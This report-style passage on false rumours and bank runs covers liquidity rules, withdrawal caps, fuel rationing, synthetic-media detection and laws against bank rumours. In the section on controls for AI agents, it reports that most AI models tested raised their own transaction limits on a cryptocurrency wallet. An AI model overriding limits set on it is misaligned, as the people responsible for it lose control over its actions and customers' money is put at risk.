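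American rules make larger banks hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of assumed withdrawals, but collateral lodged at the discount window doesn't count. Bessent wants regulators to count some of it, up to a cap, which would reward banks for preparing to borrow. In October, Bautzer (2026) described the change as close in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*. Jeffrey Lacker, a former head of the Richmond Federal Reserve, planned to argue that counting unused borrowing capacity would be "unwise", according to Koroes (2026) in *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*. Bruegel's *Can US banks have it all?* (2026) also suggested that the plan might be too generous to banks. A bank that counts its ability to borrow as a reserve may hold less cash of its own, and would then need the central bank sooner.

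*FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026) reports that the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, took the other side, pointing out that SVB's failure had shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough. He acknowledged that the stigma of borrowing remained unsolved. His argument seems the better one where speed is the problem, because thirty days' worth of bonds is little use to a bank that has to turn them into cash by the evening.

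A stricter idea is to require banks to lodge enough collateral with the central bank to cover every deposit that customers might withdraw in a run. If the central bank lent 70 cents for each dollar of collateral, a bank with the average American share of uninsured deposits, 43.3%, would have to lodge assets worth about 62% of its total deposits. Bowman called a collateral requirement a radical shift with possible unintended consequences, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman skeptical of creating collateral requirement for discount window* (2024).

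### Slowing withdrawals

A bank can stop a run at once by refusing to pay. Diamond and Dybvig showed that a credible promise to stop paying after a set number of withdrawals can prevent the run. In Diamond's example of 100 depositors, 25 need their money early. If everyone knows that the bank will stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, the other 75 can be sure of $1.81 each later and have no reason to hurry. But the bank has to know how many depositors will need their money early, because if 35 do and it stops at 25, ten of them go without.

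Daily transfer limits are gentler. A limit of $1 million per customer would have cut the first day's 1,600 withdrawals at Signature from about $18.6 billion to $1.6 billion, but it would have stopped some firms from paying their staff or suppliers. Banks' existing limits mostly apply to personal accounts, and households took little part in the 2023 runs.

Banks can also delay some large payments, mainly to stop fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. They can't use that power merely because many genuine customers want to move their money. If an account holds S$50,000 or more, major banks in Singapore hold for 24 hours, or reject, digital transfers that would take out more than half of the balance within a day. That rule might incidentally slow a run, but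 it might also frighten customers who had just read that the bank was refusing to pay.

People who expect a limit have a reason to withdraw before it starts. Suppose a firm has to pay wages on Friday. Moving its money today would cost $20 in staff time, and missing payday would cost $5,000. The firm should move the money if it thinks the chance of a freeze before Friday is above 0.4%, even if it is certain the bank is sound. This is the deposit version of the magnet effect in share trading. A false report of a coming freeze would be enough to trigger it.

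Depositors took out roughly a quarter of the money in Greek banks between November 2014 and June 2015, partly because they feared a limit on withdrawals. Many people also thought that Greece might leave the euro. The government then closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

### Money market funds in March 2020

American money market funds give better evidence, because investors could see from a published number when a limit might come. These funds invest in short-term debt, and many companies use them much like bank accounts. Under rules from 2014, funds that lent to banks and businesses could charge departing investors up to 2%, or block withdrawals for up to ten working days, if assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30% of the total. The funds had to publish that share every day.

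Suppose a $100 million fund has $42 million in such assets and uses them to pay the investors who leave. After about $17 million of withdrawals, it has $25 million of these assets out of a total of $83 million, or about 30%, which is the threshold. An investor who sees the share fall from 42% to 35% can work out that the fund may soon suspend withdrawals.

Over two weeks in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional funds of this type. The economist Lei Li and three co-authors found that investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the 30% line. Those funds also had less cash, which gave investors a reason to leave even without the rule, so the comparison probably doesn't fully isolate the rule's effect. No fund blocked withdrawals, so if the rule contributed to the run, it did so only through fear that a fund might use it.

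The SEC removed the link in July 2023, along with these funds' power under that rule to block withdrawals temporarily. It also required the funds to hold more cash. Institutional funds must now generally charge withdrawing investors for the cost of selling assets on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5%.

The small bank shows why such a charge can work better than a block. When its loans sell for 0.8, paying a departing depositor the full 1 uses up 1.25 of loans, and those who stay bear the loss. If the departing depositor received only 0.8, each withdrawal would use up one loan and everyone who stayed would still get 1.2, so nobody would gain by being first. A bank can't easily do this, though, because a deposit is meant to always be worth its full amount.

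### Controls on AI agents

Michael Barr warned that AI agents could compress a bank run into minutes. As remedies, he called for strict authentication, customers' consent to specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, Charles reports. So far, the banks have mostly kept outside AI agents away from customers' money. The details below come mainly from Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

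| Control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Barring outside agents from making transactions | Citi's policy; JPMorgan has announced a similar block until its own tools are ready |
| Letting approved services read account data but not move money | Available at Citi |
| Having a person approve money leaving the account | Bank of America's stated aim, with protocols still in development |
| Limiting what an agent can do | Recommended by Barr |
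| Giving agents their own digital identities | Suggested as a remedy |

A ban on agents works only if the bank can recognise them, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password can look like the owner. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a warning from two industry figures that banks had not built their identity checks for software acting as the customer. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests, among other remedies, giving the agent a separate digital identity, which would let the bank apply different rules to it.

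With a consent check, an AI agent could prepare a $150,000 transfer, but the bank would show the amount and recipient on the customer's phone and wait for approval. This would stop an agent from emptying an account over a forged headline while the customer was asleep. It would help less if the customer had read the same headline and might approve immediately. An agent that can only read the account could still alert thousands of customers at once, who would then move the money themselves.

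A cap on daily withdrawals would slow a run even if everyone agreed to withdraw. Suppose agents control 30% of a bank's deposits and all decide to move them. Limiting each agent to 10% of its customer's original balance per day would cut the bank's first-day loss from 30% of its deposits to 3%. The bank itself has to enforce the cap, because agents may be able to raise their own limits. Charles reports, without giving a source, that nine out of ten AI models did so on a type of cryptocurrency wallet.

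Banks have a financial motive for restricting agents as well as a safety one. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. They would have reason to keep agents out even if consent checks and caps worked well, and customers would then earn less interest. Albu reports that officials think the law may also need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

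### Caps on petrol and groceries

A shop or filling station can cap purchases within minutes, whereas extra deliveries take days. But caps have a limited effect on panic buying, because people mostly buy normal amounts earlier than they need to.

British grocery records from 2020 give a rough upper limit on how much a cap per visit could have reduced panic buying. More frequent buying accounted for about 70% of the 44% rise in the hardest-hit categories. Even if a cap had prevented every larger-than-usual purchase without causing extra trips, the rise would still have been about 31%. Supermarkets introduced many of their caps after the rush had begun, and a limit of two or three packets is hardest on large families and people shopping for neighbours.

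In September 2021 the filling-station chain EG Group limited British drivers to £30 of fuel per visit, enough for about 22 litres. In the earlier example of drivers who refill once a fortnight, someone with a 55-litre tank who tops up early buys about 21 litres on average. The cap would reduce that to about 16 litres, so the fuel would last longer. But a driver who arrives with a quarter of a tank needs 41 litres, gets 22 and has to come back after about a week, which makes the queues worse.

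EG Group introduced its cap on Friday 24 September, at the peak of the rush. Sales fell by a third the next day, but stations were also running low on fuel, and the published averages don't separate stations with a cap from stations without one. The fall in sales is therefore weak evidence that the cap worked.

The 40-litre limit at one chain in Sverdlovsk in 2026 would have barely affected top-ups in the same example, because hardly anyone topping up a 55-litre tank has room for more than 40 litres. It could still have stopped people from filling cans as well as their cars. Without sales figures from each chain, we can't tell whether the region's caps delayed the shortage or whether news of them brought more drivers to the pumps.

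A minimum purchase would target early buyers more directly. Some American states tried this during the 1979 fuel shortage. In the example, a £30 minimum would turn away about half of the drivers who came to top up, since their tanks wouldn't have room for 22 litres. It would also turn away motorcyclists and anyone who could afford only £10 of petrol that day.

A weekly quota prevents people from getting around a per-visit cap by making repeat visits. Sri Lanka introduced one for fuel in 2022, at first allowing 20 litres a week for each car. Stations scanned a code for each vehicle before selling fuel. The long queues shrank, though fuel imports were also recovering. Such a system takes weeks to build, so it can help in a long shortage, but it can help against a rumour that started that morning only if the government already has it ready.

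Exceptions reduce the harm to people who can't wait. EG Group exempted emergency services and lorries, but a care worker in an ordinary car would have had to queue again. Still, 22 litres will take most cars about 300 kilometres. A mistaken cap on petrol therefore only delays most drivers, while a mistaken freeze on a bank account can leave its owner unable to buy any petrol.

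## Detecting and correcting a false report in time

Freezing accounts or rationing petrol restricts everyone, including people who never heard the rumour. Correcting the false report would do less harm if the correction reached people before they acted. During the run on Silicon Valley Bank, it would have had to reach depositors within a few hours.

### Three ways to recognise synthetic media

A classifier is software that estimates from a file's contents whether AI made it. Developers train it on real and synthetic examples until it can tell them apart, often by faint patterns that people can't see. It can examine a file even if the maker left no mark on it. Good private classifiers are roughly 95% accurate when the AI model involved is known and nobody has tried to fool them, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026).

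Fake pictures that circulate as news are harder to detect. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had appeared in news and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs. The ten specialised image classifiers caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best overall, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 1.6%. Small edits were especially hard to catch, and most classifiers accepted both the original photograph and the altered version.

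Sharing a video makes detection harder still, because each platform compresses the file again and wipes out the faint patterns that detectors rely on. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) recompressed 10,000 clips between one and 20 times. None of the 18 classifiers caught more than 15% of the fakes when set to mistakenly flag only 1% of real videos. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), specially trained models caught 46% of fakes, but only 1.4% after simulated social sharing.

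Classifiers do better on text. Epoch AI tested three leading ones, which were almost flawless on plain AI writing but missed up to one text in five when the AI imitated a particular author, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Epoch AI tested only that one method of evasion. Bank rumours are also often only a sentence or two long, which gives a classifier little text to analyse.

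The second method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company's software adds to the pixels or sound as it makes the file, and that a matching detector can find. Google developed the best-known system, SynthID. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would use SynthID too, for images from May 2026 and audio from July. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's tests of the system against 30 common alterations, with the detector set to raise a false alarm on about one image in 1,000. Finding a SynthID watermark is therefore strong evidence that Google's or OpenAI's tools made or altered the file.

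Failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that an image is genuine. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 images from X made by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's tool found a watermark in only 36 of them, mostly because the rest dated from before the company had finished introducing it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector missed an AI-made picture after someone photographed it on a screen. A forger can also use a model that adds no watermark. The altered Australian fuel graphic was easier to trace because it still carried Gemini's visible logo, which anyone could have cropped out.

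The third method, a provenance record, can authenticate real footage as well as identify AI-made material. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the industry coalition that maintains it. A camera or editing program records where the file came from and what was done to it, then adds a digital signature made with a secret key. Software with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file or the record since it was signed.

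A screenshot removes these provenance records, and some platforms discard them when a user uploads a file. Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and stored fingerprints (codes for recognising copies of a known file). The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that only 20 gave high-confidence results. Even an intact record proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so the signer can still be lying.

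Platforms could read these signals and label AI-made posts themselves. In March 2026, the publication Indicator tested whether platforms do this by posting more than 200 AI-made images and videos. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. This was mostly an improvement on Indicator's similar audit in October 2025, when the five platforms together labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator used well-known companies' tools and did not try to hide the posts' origin, so platforms would probably label a smaller share of deliberate fakes.

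### 209 alarms for ten fakes

Suppose a bank collects 10,000 posts that mention it, and ten of them are AI-generated fakes. A classifier that catches 95% of fakes will find nine or ten of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 posts, it will add about 200 false alarms. The bank's staff will then have about 209 flagged posts to check, fewer than 5% of which are fakes. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 17 hours to check them all.

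The classifier in this example is better than most. The table applies error rates from Yu and Liu's tests to the same 10,000 posts, although the rates could differ for posts about a bank.

| Classifier | Fakes caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed one | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, images | 6.0 | 157 | 3.7% |
| PE-518, images | 2.3 | 172 | 1.3% |
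| FakeVLM, images | 6.7 | 4,948 | 0.1% |
| WaveRep, videos | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

Most alarms are false because genuine posts outnumber fakes by almost 1,000 to one. If half the posts were fakes, 98% of the assumed classifier's alarms would be correct. A fact-checker testing a video that already looks suspicious can therefore rely on its alarms much more than a bank that scans every post.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers had the same error rates but independent errors, running the 209 flagged posts through the second would leave about nine fakes and four false alarms, so 69% of the remaining posts would be fake. But in the test by Yu and colleagues, at least three quarters of the classifiers accepted the same 37% of the fakes as real, so a second classifier would often repeat the first one's mistake.

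### AI-made material can be true

Even a classifier that detected AI content perfectly would flag harmless posts among those 10,000, because people use AI for ordinary purposes. If 500 of the harmless posts contained an AI-made illustration or a paragraph edited by a chatbot, the classifier would correctly flag 510 posts, but only ten of them, about 2%, would be the fakes the bank was looking for.

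In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated. A classifier would have been right to flag the video as synthetic, but the message came from his office. A classifier could also flag a central bank's reassuring statement if the bank used AI to dub it into other languages.

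Most misleading posts that include pictures or videos use genuine ones with false captions. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, sorted about 150,000 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading. Among those with images, 60% had a genuine picture with a false caption, 23% had an edited picture and 16% had an AI-made one. For videos, the shares were 76%, 9% and 13%. Even a perfect AI detector would therefore have missed more than four fifths of the posts in each group. The AI-made share has been rising, though, and AI-made images were about one and a half times as common among the most popular posts as among the rest.

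Fact-checkers can often identify recycled footage by finding where it appeared before. Full Fact traced a clip said to show explosions in Tel Aviv in 2026 to a warehouse fire in China in 2015. People had already passed it off as an attack on Tel Aviv in 2024 and, before that, as a scene from the war in Ukraine. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can expose such a clip in minutes.

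Some general-purpose models partly avoid this problem because they also check whether the scene is plausible. Yu and colleagues report that Kimi K3 identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. But that fact came from later news, which isn't available in the first minutes of a bank rumour. Chatbots can also give confident but wrong answers. After an attack on an Iranian school in 2026, users asked X's chatbot, Grok, about a genuine photograph of the damage, and for hours its replies wrongly described the picture as old.

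### Watching how fast a claim spreads

It is more useful for a bank to know which claims are spreading than which posts are AI-made. Its software could group the 10,000 posts by the claims they make and alert staff to any claim that is spreading unusually fast. If three claims stood out, staff would have three things to check instead of 209. This would work equally well for a deepfake, a recycled video or a typed sentence. It would also detect true complaints, such as reports of a broken payment system, which the bank needs to know about anyway.

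Early detection and correction make a large difference because a claim that begins with ten posts and doubles every half-hour reaches 160 posts after two hours and 2,560 after four. Evidence from 2023 also supports monitoring the number of posts, since the amount of Twitter attention a bank received was a better guide to trouble than the tone of the posts.

Other users' replies might also help detect a false report. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), misleading posts that later received a public correction typically got their first reply disputing the facts within six minutes, and 99% had one within two hours. However, so did 79% of posts that nobody had proposed correcting, so one sceptical reply is weak evidence that a post is false. The number of such replies separated the two groups better, with medians of 15.5 and 4, but those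 counts date from almost ten hours after the post.

Banks can't monitor private messages, which leaves a serious gap. The Metro Bank rumour spread on WhatsApp, and a thousand corporate treasurers could alarm each other without a visible surge in posts. The first warning might then come from branch staff, call centres or the bank's record of outgoing payments. Someone could also use automated accounts to make a minor claim seem to be spreading and so provoke the bank into publicising it.

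### How long a correction takes

An official who knows the facts can deny a false report within minutes. In January 2024, the SEC's chair used his own account to deny the false bitcoin announcement about 15 minutes after the agency's hijacked account posted it. Arlington's fire department denied the report of an explosion at the Pentagon 23 minutes after the first widely followed account posted it. Banks in the earlier case histories took longer, responding between a few hours and about a day after the first rush.

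Crowdsourced corrections can arrive too late to stop a bank run. On X, users can propose a Community Note correcting a post, but the note becomes public only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *The Synthetic Media Shift* reports a median wait of 9.4 hours for the first proposed note on a genuine image with a false caption, and 11.7 hours on an AI-made image. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 until raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found shorter waits of six to seven hours for each stage. Even at that speed, a verdict would take about 13 hours, longer than the ten hours in which depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank.

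Most notes never appear. In *Beyond the Crowd*, 88% did not get enough votes for any verdict. AI-made videos did better, as 36% of those with notes eventually had at least one note that got a verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that people agree about a fake more easily once someone has pointed out its flaws or run it through a detection tool. A claim that a bank is short of cash has no such flaws to point out.

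*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how many reposts a public note prevented, depending on how soon it appeared.

| Time from post to public note | Average reposts prevented |
|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 673 |
| 12–23 hours | 285 |
| 23–47 hours | 95 |
| Over 47 hours | About 2, which could be chance |

Speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because users are likely to correct the fastest-spreading posts first, and those have the most reposts left to prevent. Very late notes may do some harm. Posts that received a note after more than 47 hours went on to gain more views and replies than expected, possibly because the note drew attention to something people had forgotten.

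Professional fact-checks can be slower than either. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) appeared six days after the post it examined. The video posed no financial risk, so there was little reason to hurry, and a fact-checker would presumably treat a bank rumour as more urgent.

### Do denials calm people or alarm them?

Corrections generally make people less likely to believe a false post. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews experiments in which notes helped readers recognise misleading posts, and readers trusted them more than bare warning labels. In one experiment, notes worked better than links to related news articles against rumours of good news, but worse against rumours of bad news. A bank rumour is bad news, so this result favours linking to independent reporting over attaching a short rebuttal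 to the post. Notes also provoked angrier replies.

None of these experiments involved readers' own savings. Searches found no experiment that showed people a false report about their bank and then tested the bank's denial. The closest evidence is the 2023 survey by Sandri and colleagues, in which reassuring messages had mixed effects. On the day of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, its chief executive urged venture capital clients to stay calm, but they kept withdrawing. They might have withdrawn whatever he said, because the bank's losses were real.

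A denial can also spread the rumour to people who had not heard it, as may have happened with toilet paper in Japan in 2020. It is probably best to reply where the rumour is already circulating and to issue a general statement only if it spreads further. A statement that gives depositors something to check, such as a working transfer service or a central bank's confirmation that it is ready to lend, should also work better than a request for calm. This advice comes from the theory and the case histories, but nobody has tested it in a controlled way during a run.

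### What banks and regulators can prepare

A bank can save time by deciding who may issue a statement and having lawyers approve most of its wording before a rumour starts. The statement still needs the facts of the day, and it should promise only what the treasury department has confirmed that hour, because a broken promise like First Investment Bank's undermines the denial.

Customers and reporters also need to know where a genuine statement would appear. Banks and regulators can list their official accounts on their websites, protect those accounts against hijacking and keep a second channel in case they lose one. Two-factor authentication, an extra login check, was off on the SEC's account when the intruder got in, but the agency corrected the false post through its chair's separate account.

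Digital signatures can give software the more exact test of authenticity it needs. A bank would sign each announcement with its secret key and publish the matching public key. A trading program or an AI agent managing a company's deposits could then check in a fraction of a second that the bank had issued the announcement and nobody had altered it. If the bank signed everything, an unsigned notice that it had suspended withdrawals would give the program a reason to wait. Provenance records use the same principle and could show who issued a video of a bank's chief executive or a region's governor.

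Signing messages with a secret key would help most against impersonation, as with the hijacked Associated Press and SEC accounts, provided that the thief did not also have the key. It would not help with an anonymous customer's claim that a transfer has failed. First Investment Bank could have signed its promise to pay everyone, but a valid signature would not have shown whether the bank could keep that promise.

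### What the law covers

Market-manipulation laws cover many false reports meant to move prices. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans materially false statements in connection with trading securities, if the person acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation also covers rumours spread by someone who ought to have known they were false. Both laws apply whether or not AI was used.

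In 2015 the SEC charged James Craig, a trader in Scotland, with posting false reports about two companies from Twitter accounts that imitated well-known research firms. The posts were ordinary text. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, about 100 times the percentage fall after the Pentagon story. Craig made almost nothing from it. The case supports the earlier suspicion that small companies are easier targets than the whole market.

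Someone who spreads a rumour only to cause a bank run may fall outside these laws, since an ordinary deposit isn't a security. Some places have separate laws for that. Texas, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly spread an untrue statement that damages a bank's financial reputation. In June 2014, Bulgarian authorities detained several people on suspicion of spreading false information about banks. A detention is much weaker evidence than a conviction, and it remains unclear who organised the messages about First Investment Bank.

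The EU's AI Act requires labels based on how material was made. Since 2 August 2026, deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest must carry a clear label, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). These duties are mandatory, although the code is voluntary. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and a publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act defines a deepfake broadly enough to include a realistic picture of an invented queue outside a real bank.

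AI companies have a separate duty to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. This duty applied from 2 August to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

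The EU rules and a new California law both call for public detection tools, but in August 2026 seven of the 13 companies in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* did not seem to have one. Only one company's tool recognised all the test images that its own AI had made. The duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and criminals can ignore it. The marking rules may be more useful for catching careless forgers and making material from major AI companies easier to trace.

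### The risk of silencing true warnings

Laws against bank rumours could have silenced the investor who described Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses on Twitter in January 2023. The thread was alarming and bad for the bank's reputation, and the bank could have called it misleading, but it proved right seven weeks later. Depositors and regulators need such warnings, and people will publish fewer of them if they could face police action for a mistake.

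Authorities have sometimes acted against people for what they said or published about banks and other companies. In November 2008, just after the Latvian state took over Parex, the country's second largest bank, the security police held an economics lecturer, Dmitrijs Smirnovs, for two days. He had advised people in a newspaper discussion not to keep their money in banks. In 2019 the German regulator BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists who had reported on fraud at Wirecard. Prosecutors dropped the case only after the company had collapsed. In January 2015 Bulgaria's financial regulator fined the newspaper publisher Economedia over its reporting about banks, partly because it would not name its sources.

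Defenders of these laws reply that an honest warning is safe if prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew it was false. This requirement protects honest speakers in court and is a good reason to prefer the Texas wording to a ban on anything that might cause alarm. It protects them less during a run, because police and regulators have to act before anyone knows whether the bank is sound. They also rely on information from officials who want the run to stop and may misjudge the bank, as the KTB case showed.

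Even a few prosecutions might deter people from starting a bank run for profit, but an anonymous forger in another country has less to fear than an analyst who writes under her own name. A conviction months later also can't return deposits to the bank. Adding a correction to a post is safer than removing it, because readers can still see the original warning and judge the bank's answer. However, public notes from X's users usually come too late.

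Laws against impersonation and account hijacking avoid much of this difficulty. Eric Council, who helped take over the SEC's account in 2024, received a 14-month prison sentence for conspiring to commit identity theft and fraud, and the court did not have to decide what bitcoin was worth. Likewise, a prosecutor could prove that someone had faked a video of a bank's chief executive without showing that the bank was sound. Such laws would not cover a false message that customers forward under their own names, like the one about Metro Bank, and the bank would still have to answer it.
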